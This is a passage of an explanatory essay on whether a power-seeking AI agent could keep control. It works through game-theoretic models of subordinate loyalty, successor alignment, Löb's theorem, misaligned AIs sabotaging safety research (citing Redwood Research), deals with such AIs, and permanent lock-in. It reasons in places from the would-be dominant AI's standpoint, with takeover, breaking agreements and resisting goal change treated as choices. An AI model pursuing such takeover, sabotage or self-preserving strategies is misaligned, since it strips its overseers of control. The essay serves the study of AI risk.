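| No labels | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True family labels | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

Agents sided with others that had the same label even when the label was false. Without labels, they didn't side with their real relatives. Visible labels also lowered the groups' average success rate from 96% to 81%. If A's copies behaved like this, an outsider could win their support by claiming to be one of them.

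The bias is weaker in some other settings. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often models gave in to a majority. The rate rose from 13.3% to 16.4% when the majority came from the model's own family, but the increase was not statistically significant.

These games have small stakes, and the instructions largely determine the agents' goals, so the games provide little evidence about how copies would behave if they could seize control of a data center. They do show that current models do not reliably cooperate with their own copies.

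### Groups of copies that act as one

Competition might produce more dependable copies. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. Such a mind would be easy to copy, but the copies would grow apart as their experiences differed. Shulman argues that selection would favor *superorganisms*, groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. In the abstract for an Oxford Martin School talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he extends the argument to intelligent software in general and compares these groups to social insects.

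Suppose two companies each use 1,000 copies of an AI worker. In the first, copies whose goals have drifted let their owner delete them and restore a saved version. In the second, drifted copies resist and hide. The first company can keep its workforce united at little cost, while the second has to pay for guards. If the companies compete for long enough, copies that accept deletion will probably become more common.

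This helps A only if A has a goal that its copies can share. An agent that wants to remain the one in control isn't willing to be deleted, and neither are its exact copies. Competition also takes time, so A can't rely on it to fix the first copies it makes.

In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger expects that if the first advanced AI has the goals its developers intended, later ones probably will too, and if it doesn't, they probably won't. One reader objected that people might train copies of a well-behaved system to behave badly. The same learning method could then produce systems with quite different goals.

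Similarity among copies makes small rebellions less likely but large ones more likely. Suppose A has 1,000 copies, and each has a 0.1% chance of turning against it in a given year. If these chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one copy will rebel, but hundreds of loyal copies will be able to stop it. If the copies are so alike that whatever turns one turns them all, there is only a 0.1% chance of any rebellion, but A would face all 1,000 at once. A rival might cause this deliberately by finding a message that turns one copy and sending it to the rest.

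### Loyalty and competence

Instead of using copies of itself, A could build or hire subordinates with different abilities and make sure that none of them was capable enough to replace it. But those subordinates may then be too weak to defend A.

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study this problem in dictatorships. They model a ruler who appoints a chief minister, or vizier, to deal with the ruler's enemies. A competent vizier is better at telling weak enemies from strong ones, so he can also better judge when he would gain from treason.

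For example, suppose an enemy offers the vizier a bribe worth 2 for doing nothing, but can pay only if it wins. There is a 30% chance that the enemy is strong enough to win. An incompetent vizier can't tell whether it is, so treason is worth 0.6 to him on average, and a salary of more than 0.6 will keep him loyal. A competent vizier can tell, and when the enemy is strong enough, treason is worth 2 to him, so the ruler has to pay more than 2 to be sure of his loyalty.

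The ruler may therefore choose a less competent vizier, who is cheaper and more loyal. A completely incompetent one would be no better, because he would waste resources on enemies who were never dangerous. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin calls this a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but can't be used for precise forecasts.

A later model by Egorov and Sonin adds repression. A ruler who represses opponents faces fewer threats but has more to lose if one succeeds, so loyalty matters even more relative to competence. The ruler may then make a disastrous decision that better-informed subordinates have no chance to prevent. If A keeps its lead by disabling weaker agents, it could likewise end up with subordinates that are safe to command but bad at noticing danger.

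### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that the usual account of this problem is incomplete, because a general who seizes power still has to deal with the enemy the army was supposed to fight.

In the model, the ruler chooses a general and decides how many resources to give him. The general's strength, x, is his competence multiplied by those resources. His chance of beating an opponent of strength y is x/(x + y). The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, and an outside threat has a strength of T. Ruling is worth 1 to the general and serving the ruler is worth b, but he gets nothing if he loses to either the guards or the outside threat. Attempting a coup also reduces his payoff by c.

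Suppose b is 0.25, c is 0.30 and the general's strength is 4. He has an 80% chance of beating the guards, and the same chance of beating the outside threat if its strength is 1. A coup is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.30 = 0.34 to him, while loyalty is worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20.

| Strength of outside threat | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The general rebels when the threat is small and stays loyal when it is large, because there is little point in seizing a government that is likely to fall. In general, he stays loyal if

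T ≥ (x/c) × [x/(x + 1) − (b + c)]

With these numbers, the threat must have a strength of at least 3.3.

If the ruler knows how large the threat is, no coup happens in the model. The ruler hires the most competent general available and limits his resources if necessary. Suppose this general is 16 times as competent as the ruler. Against a threat of 4, the ruler can safely give him enough resources for a strength of 4, which is also the best amount after allowing for its cost. Against a threat of 1, the ruler would like to give him enough for a strength of 3, but has to stop at about 2.2 to keep him loyal.

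The dilemma returns if only the general knows how large the threat is, because the ruler then has to risk either a coup or a weaker defense. If the ruler prepares for a threat of 4 and it turns out to be 1, the general will attempt a coup and will probably succeed. If the ruler prepares for 1 and faces 4, the general will be loyal but will have only a 35% chance of winning, instead of 50%.

McMahon and Slantchev therefore reject the idea that a ruler should choose incompetent subordinates. In their model, the ruler pays for resources but not for competence, so it is cheaper to hire an able general and give him a smaller army. They object that the vizier model treats competence as knowledge about the enemy and leaves out the ability to defeat it. But their result depends on the ruler knowing exactly how competent the general is and how much he gains from loyalty. A ruler who underestimated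 a general's competence would give him too many resources.

### What changes when the subordinates are AI systems?

Some of this applies directly to A. Subordinates that run its power plants or guard its chips could use those resources against it. A must either limit those resources, which leaves it weaker against outside rivals, or accept a greater risk of rebellion. A strong rival might make A's subordinates more loyal, and they might become dangerous when that rival collapses.

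This last effect could be weaker for AI systems. McMahon and Slantchev assume that a general gets nothing if the outside threat wins. But a system that runs power plants would be useful to whoever owned them, so a new leader might keep it. The system could then betray A just by not defending it, without attempting a coup.

Being able to inspect its subordinates would remove much of A's guardianship dilemma. If A could read everything they knew about outside threats, it would know how much power it could safely give them. It could also appoint a well-informed vizier and check whether the vizier was considering a bribe. But A can't personally inspect thousands of subordinates while doing its other work. It would have to delegate the inspections, and the inspectors could conspire with the subordinates they were supposed to check.

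Unlike a human ruler with a single loyal and brilliant general, an AI agent could copy such a subordinate and use it everywhere, so it might not have to sacrifice competence for loyalty. But the copies would find it easier to rebel together. McMahon and Slantchev point out that coup plotters have to recruit allies in secret and trust them not to back out. Copies that reason alike might avoid some of these problems, since each could predict what the others would do.

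Some AI agents already organize themselves without instructions. Del Giudice and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the evaluation group METR in which roughly 700 of about 1,200 separately launched agents organized on a shared message board, with roles that nobody had designed. This suggests that a leader can't assume its subordinates will stay isolated from one another, though organizing in this way isn't a rebellion.

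Dictators often protect themselves by keeping rival security forces and making it hard for their commanders to communicate. A could similarly use systems with different training, so that a single message or flaw wouldn't turn them all against it. It might have to hide which system was which, since visible labels made the mixed groups in Del Giudice and colleagues' experiments less successful. It would also have to find several loyal designs instead of one.

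Retraining could do more than any of these precautions, because it could change what a subordinate wants. A ruler can offer a human general money and status but can't change his ambitions directly. McMahon and Slantchev assume that every general would like to rule, which in their model means that b + c is less than 1. If A could train its general to value service at 0.7 instead of 0.25, b + c would equal 1, and the general would stay loyal no matter how strong he was or how small the threat.

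But the retraining has to work, and a subordinate that wants to keep its present goals has a reason to pretend that it worked. A more capable replacement would be better at pretending. A also can't just copy its own goal, "that I keep control", into a subordinate, because "I" would then mean the subordinate, and A would have created a rival. The goal would have to be "that A keeps control", and the subordinate would then need some way to recognize A after A had copied, retrained or upgraded itself.

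## Can an agent stay in control of a more capable successor?

A can limit what its subordinates are able to do, but a *successor* is by definition more capable than A. The successor may be a new system or a version of A that has rewritten itself. If its goals differ from A's, A will have built a rival that ends A's lead. But if A doesn't build a successor, someone else's may overtake it.

### Build or be passed

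Suppose A and its rival R each hold half of all power, and either can build a successor. A successor always defeats an agent that hasn't built one, and two successors divide everything equally. Each has a 40% chance of sharing its builder's goals, and if it doesn't, its builder gets nothing. The table shows the share each side can expect, with A's first:

| | R builds | R holds back |
|---|---|---|
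| A builds | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4, 0 |
| A holds back | 0, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If R holds back, A should too, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. If R builds, A should build, because 0.2 is more than nothing. Let p be the chance that a successor shares its builder's goals, and q the chance that R builds. A does better by building if

p > (1 − q) / (2 − q)

When p is 40%, A should build if it thinks the chance that R will build is more than one in three. If A thinks that chance is 80%, a p of 17% is enough, so A could be right to build a successor that will probably turn against it.

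Holding back is harder to sustain when one side is ahead. Suppose A has 80% of all power and R has 20%. R can expect 40% from building alone, twice what it has, so it will build whatever A does. A then has to build as well and can expect only 20% instead of 80%. A could avoid this by giving R slightly more than 40% to hold back, but R would have to trust A to keep giving it that share.

These numbers are illustrations, based on the assumption that a winner leaves the loser nothing. If R's successor would leave A a fifth of everything, A would gain nothing by building even if R was certain to build. Otherwise, A's decision depends heavily on p, which is hard for A to estimate for an agent more capable than itself.

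### Trusting something smarter

If A could predict every move of a chess program, A could play just as well by making the same moves. As Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains, when a chess program gets stronger, we become more confident that it will win and less confident about its next move. Similarly, A has to approve a successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do.

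Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes their paper, the usual model of a rational agent, which chooses whatever maximizes its expected utility, doesn't capture this reasoning. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the difficulty to an assumption called logical omniscience, under which an agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Such an agent could read its successor's code and know what the successor would do, so it would never need to trust the successor.

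Fallenstein and Soares therefore reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They didn't expect real agents to base all their behavior on proofs, but in 2015 they thought formal proof was the best available model of abstract reasoning.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose A wants to eradicate malaria, and takes an action only if it can prove that the action will help. Its proofs use a fixed set of axioms and inference rules, T. A is considering a successor that also uses T and acts only on such proofs, but finds them much faster.

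A knows that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action helps, but A doesn't know which actions the successor will take. To approve the successor, A has to show that whenever T proves that an action helps, the action does help. A therefore needs T to establish that T's own proofs are reliable.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that this leads to disaster. Let F be the false statement "deleting A's files helps to eradicate malaria". In any system that can handle basic arithmetic, one can construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then F is true". If T trusted its own proofs, A could use T to reason as follows:

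1. Suppose T proves L.
2. T can check its own proofs, so T also proves that it proves L.
3. L means that if T proves L, then F is true. Combining this with step 2, T proves F.
4. T's proofs are reliable, so F is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if T proves L, then F is true. But that is what L means, so T has now proved L.
6. Since T has proved L, F is true.

Agent A has proved that deleting its files helps to eradicate malaria, and it could prove anything else in the same way. Its rule of acting only on proofs would therefore allow any action.

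The argument doesn't depend on the successor being smarter than A, so it also applies to A itself tomorrow if A is still using T. A therefore can't avoid the obstacle by refusing to build a successor. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* raises the question of why an agent that can't trust its own reasoning should think its continued existence is valuable. Proof seems to be too strict a standard for trust, since any agent that makes long-term plans has to rely on its future self.

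### What the partial solutions cost

An agent could require its successor to use a weaker proof system. If T3 consists of T2 plus the assumption that T2's proofs are reliable, an agent that uses T3 can approve a successor that uses T2. If T2 extends T1 in the same way, that successor can approve one that uses T1. Each successor may be faster than its builder, but it can't prove some things its builder could. The last agent in the chain can't approve any successor, and starting with a thousand levels instead of three only delays this.

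Researchers have also looked for systems in which the chain never ends. *Embedded Agency* describes a danger of such systems, called the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose A has to release a vaccine at some point, and each version of A can either release it today or leave it to the next version. If every version trusts the next to make sure it comes out, every version can wait, and the vaccine is never released. These agents are consistent, but they trust their successors without a good reason.

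Another approach changes the rules of reasoning. The argument above assumes that A can combine things it has proved, and that whenever it proves something, it can also prove that it has proved it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief make similar assumptions and become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way. The paper offers two logics that avoid the contradiction by weakening those assumptions, so an agent that uses them loses some ordinary inferences.

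A could also settle for being almost certain. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this, and counts one agent as trusting another if it wouldn't modify the other given the chance.

They first consider an agent that chooses its whole plan at the start, including how to respond to anything it might observe. If results depend only on what the agent does, not on how its mind works, it never does better by planning to modify itself. But this agent has already made all its later choices, so it never has to trust anything smarter than its present self.

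An agent that makes one choice at a time is more realistic, but it can get stuck with a worse outcome than it could have had. Suppose it has to choose twice between a green button and a red one, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one too and get $5. To prove that such an agent trusts itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that it never gets stuck in this way. They call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable", and then sketch a version with more detailed assumptions.

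Their theorems also show only that an agent has no reason to change itself. A wants to know whether a more capable agent with a different design will keep its goals, which is a harder question. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests approximate trust over a limited period instead of complete certification. Even for that, an AI would need an accurate model of how it processes information, makes mistakes and responds to changes in its own design.

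### Can A test its successor instead?

A might run each proposed successor through an automated check. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no check can accept every real improvement, reject everything else and always finish. Their proof uses a program that runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong in both cases.

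Moser and colleagues show that no check, even a randomized one, can keep its chance of error at or below one-third for every possible program. Searching a list of proposals for just one good successor doesn't help either, because whoever writes the list can include a program that reacts to the search.

These results mean that every check fails on some programs, not that A will usually be wrong. A can also choose which kind of error to make. A check that rejects every successor never accepts a bad one, but it also rejects all the good ones. If A makes its check stricter, p goes up, but A also rejects more good designs, which gives R more time to build.

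If A limits how long each test runs and how many candidates it considers, it can test them all and pick one that scores better than its current version. But a better score doesn't always mean a better successor. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the test score and lower true performance. Suppose A's tests cover one month of work. A would approve every new version that does slightly better during that month, even if each is slightly more likely to abandon A's goals a year later.

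Small risks add up over generations, just as displacement risk adds up over years. If each successor has a 98% chance of keeping its builder's goals, A's goals have about a 36% chance of surviving 50 generations. At one generation a month, 50 generations take just over four years. So A's successors could stay ahead of everyone else while A's goals disappear.

### Would an agent refuse to improve itself?

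Many accounts of AI risk assume that an AI would improve itself as soon as it could. The usual reason is that being smarter helps with almost any goal (*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). But Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI has much the same reason as humans to fear a more capable system.

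Salib relies on *goal misgeneralization*, in which an AI learns to pursue something that coincided with reward during training instead of what its developers intended. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, so it learned to collect every key it could find. In an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

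Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to care about bending metal. The AI trains a successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is faster than bending them, and it may come to care about casting instead. The developers would consider it an improvement because it makes more paper clips, but the first AI, which still wants metal bent, would have a more capable rival.

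One reply to Salib is that an AI, unlike a human, can copy its goals. Salib answers that an AI can copy the formula that determined its rewards, but that formula isn't the same as what the AI learned to want. Its actual goals are spread across billions of parameters, and nobody yet knows how to find them and transfer them to a different mind. An exact copy would keep the goals, but if they were indexical, like "that I keep control", the copy would want control for itself and so compete with the original. Salib expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself.

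This protects humans less if an AI's goals are simple. An AI would find it easier to check that a successor still aims to make as much bent metal as possible than that it has kept a complicated mixture of values. Agents with simple goals might therefore be the first to improve themselves.

A might also try to add capability without building a separate successor. Salib argues that A would be no safer rewriting its own code, because a new version with different goals would want to keep them. Salib considers faster hardware less risky, but A might have to build a chip factory to get it, and people could notice. A mind running thousands of times faster might also develop new priorities.

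Some improvements seem safer than Salib allows. A could replace part of its software with a faster version that gives the same output for every input, and in some cases it could prove the two equivalent. It could also rent or steal existing chips instead of building a factory. But speed can change what A does, because a faster mind can do more thinking before a deadline and may reach a different decision.

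Salib also considers the order in which an AI would become able to recognize the danger, improve itself, and give a successor its own goals. Most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody knows how to give a more capable system exactly the intended goals. Salib therefore expects AIs to acquire the abilities in that order. An AI would be able to improve itself before it could do so safely, and would stop at roughly human level until it learned how to give a successor its goals. If transferring goals were easier than improving AI, self-improvement could go ahead without a pause, but then humans would probably also find it easy to give AI the goals they wanted.

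AIs may not get to decide whether to pause. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively …* objects that developers will have AIs work on self-improvement whatever the AIs prefer, and that this has already begun. AI systems now do a good deal of AI research, and capabilities haven't leveled off as Salib predicted. This shows that progress doesn't depend on AIs wanting it, but it is weak evidence about how an agent like A would choose, since today's systems may have no lasting goals to protect.

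Salib suggests that AIs could resist by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. They would also have to restrain one another. In the table at the start of this section, neither side gains by building if it expects the other to hold back. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, and Salib notes that it may be easier to resolve than a Prisoner's Dilemma. AIs might resolve it better than humans would, because there could be very few of them at first and they might be able to read each other's code.

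But the table is a stag hunt only while p is below 0.5. If p were 0.6, A could expect 0.6 from building alone and only 0.5 from holding back, so A would build even if it was sure that R wouldn't. Both would then build and get 0.3 each. Better methods for transferring goals could therefore restart the race before they were good enough to make it safe.

Salib's argument is strongest for an agent with no rivals. In the model, an agent that already controls everything gains nothing by building a successor. Another commenter on the same post expects that an AI could take over the world before it could build a more powerful AI that perfectly shared its values. If so, A might try to eliminate its rivals first and then take as long as it needed to design a successor.

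### When someone else builds the successor

Recent AI models have typically held first place for only weeks or months before a newer model replaced them. If A is such a model, its developer will probably build its successor, and A may have little say in the design.

*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical *misaligned* AI, one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended. In March 2028, this AI would like to take power but knows it would fail. It behaves well most of the time, quietly sabotages some safety research, and never attempts a takeover. In December the company deploys a more capable model, which is also misaligned and eventually takes over.

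The earlier AI gains from this only if a successor takes power and is also willing to serve the earlier AI's goals. Redwood Research describes three ways in which a successor might come to serve those goals:

| Route | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The successor happens to have the same goals | Very unlikely if the goals refer to the earlier AI itself |
| The successor rewards the earlier AI for its help | They can't agree on terms in advance, because the successor doesn't exist yet |
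| The earlier AI secretly shapes the successor's training | Its developers failed to control its own goals, and it would have to do better while hiding from them |

Redwood Research compares the hope of a reward to betraying a besieged city to the army outside, which has had mixed results for traitors.

A deal with humans may serve the AI better. The AI would reveal that it was misaligned, stop sabotaging research and report security flaws. In return, the developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money could stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the agreement.

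Suppose there is a 40% chance that a successor takes over, and a 2% chance that it would then serve A's goals. If A waits, its expected share is 0.4 × 2%, or 0.8% of everything. Now suppose humans offer A 2% of everything, and that if A accepts, there is a 70% chance that they stay in control and an 80% chance that they then keep their promise. A's expected share from the deal is 0.7 × 0.8 × 2%, or about 1.1%, so A should accept.

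The advantage is much greater if A has modest goals. If A wants only one data center, the deal gives it a 56% chance of getting one, compared with 0.8% if it waits.

The commitment problem makes such deals difficult. Humans might learn the AI's secrets and then refuse to pay, leaving the AI with nothing left to bargain with. The AI also can't easily prove that it will behave well when nobody is checking. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and check soon, such as payment for immediate evidence of misalignment.

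That post also points out that a developer or a research group can't promise resources that belong to future humanity. There may be little time to make a deal, too. If AI improves very quickly, developers may go from having an AI they control so well that they don't need to pay it to having one so powerful that they can't offer it enough.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some agreements benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. For example, two agents with equal chances of winning everything might both prefer to promise each other half, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to make that promise. An AI that expects to be replaced should therefore negotiate while humans are still worried about its successor. Such a deal wouldn't let the AI control its successor, but it could give the AI a share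 of whatever the humans keep.

### Does competition choose the successor's goals?

If agents learn to pass on their goals perfectly, competition might stop affecting which goals survive. An agent that cared only about fighting malaria could work as hard and save as much as its most ambitious competitor, then spend its gains on that goal. Competition would still select for good strategies, but agents with any goal could adopt them.

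But A can't copy a strategy of building successors without checking their goals. Suppose A needs six months to design each successor and another six to check it, while a third agent, C, skips the checks. Each generation is twice as capable as the last. After five years, A's line has gone through 5 generations and is 32 times as capable as at the start, while C's has gone through 10 and is 1,024 times as capable.

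If each of A's successors has a 99% chance of keeping its builder's goals, A's goals have a 95% chance of surviving the five years. If the chance is 80% for each of C's successors, C's goals have only an 11% chance of surviving. C's line would overtake A's, but it probably wouldn't have C's original goals.

This result would be bad for C if it wanted something specific, but good if it only wanted powerful descendants, whatever their goals. Competition may therefore favor agents that don't mind what goals their successors have. Similarly, many human colonies broke away from the countries that founded them, and some became more powerful than those countries.

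There is also pressure toward carefulness. Careful agents pass their carefulness on because their successors resemble them, while a careless agent may produce careful descendants. Competition might therefore favor an intermediate amount of checking that depends on the circumstances. Goals would then keep changing, though later agents might still inherit much from earlier ones.

How much goals change depends largely on how long checking takes. If an AI kept its goals in a separate component, it could leave that component alone and improve everything else. Today's systems don't work this way, and a component labeled "goals" might not control what an AI does. But if A could check each successor in six days instead of six months, then over five years its line would go through nearly as many generations as C's, and C would gain very little by taking the risk.

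## Could dominance, once won, be made permanent?

Suppose A outpaces its rivals, survives every coalition and keeps its subordinates loyal, until nobody can challenge it. A could then safely break its agreement with B, but only if A's dominance lasted.

### How fast must the risk fall?

If A faces the same risk of being displaced every year, its chance of leading forever is zero, however small that risk is. At 2% a year, A has about one chance in 600 million of keeping its lead for a thousand years.

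In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) works out what anything, from the data on a hard drive to a civilization, would need to survive indefinitely. The yearly risk has to keep falling toward zero, fast enough that the risks of all future years add up to a finite total.

Suppose A's risk starts at a rate of 2% a year and halves every ten years. It is 1% after ten years, 0.5% after twenty and about 0.002% after a hundred. The total over all future time is

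H = 0.02 × 10 / ln 2 ≈ 0.29

and the probability that A never loses its lead is

e^(−H) ≈ 75%

A then faces no more risk in the whole of the future than it would in about 14 years at the starting rate. Statisticians call the share of cases that never fail the *cure fraction*, a term that *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) explains in a review of research on human lifespans. The cure fraction depends heavily on how fast the risk falls:

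| Time for the risk to halve | Chance of leading forever |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 87% |
| 10 years | 75% |
| 25 years | 49% |
| 50 years | 24% |
| 100 years | 6% |
| Never | 0% |

A's risk of losing its dominance could fall every year and still not fall fast enough to make that dominance permanent. If the risk is 2% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of that in the third and so on, the yearly risks add up without limit, and A will eventually lose. But A would still have about a 65% chance of lasting a billion years, which would probably be good enough for it.

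Over long periods, a small risk that never goes away does much more damage than a larger one that keeps shrinking. Suppose the original 2% halves every ten years, but A also faces a permanent risk of one in 100,000 a year. Its chance of lasting 100,000 years is about 28%, and its chance of lasting a million years is about one in 30,000. So an argument for permanent dominance has to deal with every source of risk, including minor ones.

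### Storing goals without errors

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in detail that advanced AI could remove most of these risks. They assume *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This would be *lock-in*, in which an institution or set of goals lasts for a very long time because nothing can dislodge it.

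The institution would need a record of its goals that never decays. A written constitution leaves later readers to guess what its authors would have thought about new problems. An institution that could store whole minds, either AI systems or digital copies of human brains, could instead start one up and ask it.

Digital storage lets an institution correct small errors. Suppose each copy of a stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping between checks. If the institution keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of an error is about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%. The same method works for computation if several machines perform each step and the most common result goes on to the next.

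This works only if the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a computer damages every copy inside it, so the institution would have to spread its copies around the world. Eubanks considers someone who adds one backup drive every year and replaces any that fail. Even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing in a given year, the data still has a 29% chance of lasting forever. But if there is any constant chance of an event that destroys all the drives at once, the data will eventually be lost.

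### Keeping the institution faithful

An AI system can have a perfect record of its original goals and still stop following them. It has to learn in order to act in a changing world, and that learning may change its goals.

Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could manage this more easily than today's AI developers can. It could use systems of roughly human ability, so it would never have to trust anything smarter than itself, which was A's main difficulty with a successor. It could also use slow and expensive checks, because it could stop others from gaining ground by skipping them.

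For routine work, the institution could keep resetting its AI systems to a thoroughly tested state. For a difficult decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each the evidence in a different order, and see whether they agreed. If an argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could stop exposing them to it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technology altogether, so that it never had to apply its original goals to anything new.

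Testing could miss a system that might behave badly only when it sees something its testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system closely whenever such an input appears, and reading its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They consider this part of their case less certain than the others. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't show that they have ruled out every source of drift.

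### Keeping everyone else out

Past regimes have fallen to invasion, succession struggles, new technology and rebellion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost World War II. An institution that governed the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Its AI staff wouldn't age, and they wouldn't launch a coup if they stayed loyal.

Natural disasters would remain a threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that they have about a one in 10,000 chance of ending humanity's prospects this century. If that risk stayed the same every century, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving them for a million years. An AI civilization should do better. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten humans mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills crops, while AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

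The institution would also have to prevent revolts by people and by AI systems it didn't control. At the extreme, it could assign one loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times the output of the world economy. If computing became 100 times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion a year, and AI might have made the world much richer by then.

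Finnveden and colleagues think far less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into unclaimed parts of space. They are least sure about computer security, because one successful hack might do more damage in a centralized world than in a divided one.

### Feasible is not the same as likely

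The argument applies only if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that it could then last for millions of years on Earth, because it would need no further progress to survive that long. Leaving aside alien civilizations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

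These claims are mostly about what is feasible. Finnveden and colleagues say little about whether anyone will build such an institution, and they accept that almost nobody may want to lock in goals they could never revise.

There is a general reason to expect some kind of lock-in. If the world has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. A 1% chance each year adds up to a 63% chance within a century. But this doesn't favor A in particular, because lock-in might happen after another agent has displaced A.

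Lock-in also preserves an agent's goals without necessarily preserving the agent. If A wants to eradicate malaria, a faithful institution will do that whether or not A still exists. But if A wants to stay in control itself, the institution has to recognize A after A has changed, which is as hard for the institution as it is for A's subordinates. If A changes its mind after a thousand years, an institution that trusts only the original version might treat the present A as the one that has drifted.

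### Buying time

A could make its rule permanent in stages. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes a government that can secure its power for only 10 years, but uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

Suppose A has a 98% chance of surviving each of these terms. It then has about a 67% chance of surviving 20 terms, which together last more than 10 million years. If its chance of surviving each term is only 90%, that figure drops to 12%. In both cases A will eventually lose unless later terms are also safer than earlier ones, but making each term twice as long as the last greatly delays the loss.

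### The end of surprise inventions

Most of the earlier threats to A's lead came from new technology, such as a better weapon or a more capable successor. These threats would end at *technological maturity*, Bostrom's term for the point when a civilization has invented every major technology. MacAskill expects disruption to decline even before then, because fewer discoveries will be left to make. Better prediction would also help a leader avoid losing power by mistake.

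But technological maturity would also end A's technological lead, since followers can catch up once the leader has nothing left to invent. To stay ahead, A would have to turn its lead into something rivals couldn't copy.

In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson suggests that a country could make its lead permanent by claiming energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Suppose a country has 90% of world output because of better technology, and claims 90% of the solar system's energy while it is ahead. When the others match its technology, it will still have nine times as much energy as all of them combined.

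Davidson leaves open whether a smaller lead would be enough. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources in space, especially if others saw what was coming and resisted. Its lead would then stay the same. If moving first brought a large advantage, the same country might take more than 90%.

The race to claim other star systems could also be short. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, the balance of power at that moment could last indefinitely. Auctioning star systems would have a similar effect, but it would favor whoever was richest at the time.

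### Could A defend what it claimed?

These claims will last only if defending territory in space is easier than taking it. In a video for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin describes AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two civilizations in neighboring galaxies, 2.5 million light-years apart. Each civilization fills its own galaxy and has nothing useful left to invent.

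| Weapon | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers | They arrive without warning and could destroy an Earth-sized planet in about a thousandth of a second | They take 2.5 million years to arrive, so they miss anything that moves unpredictably |
| Fast projectiles | They can steer toward a moving target | The defender may have 250,000 years of warning, and only has to push them slightly off course |
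| Invasion fleets | They could take territory | They have to slow down, which makes them visible and expensive to send |

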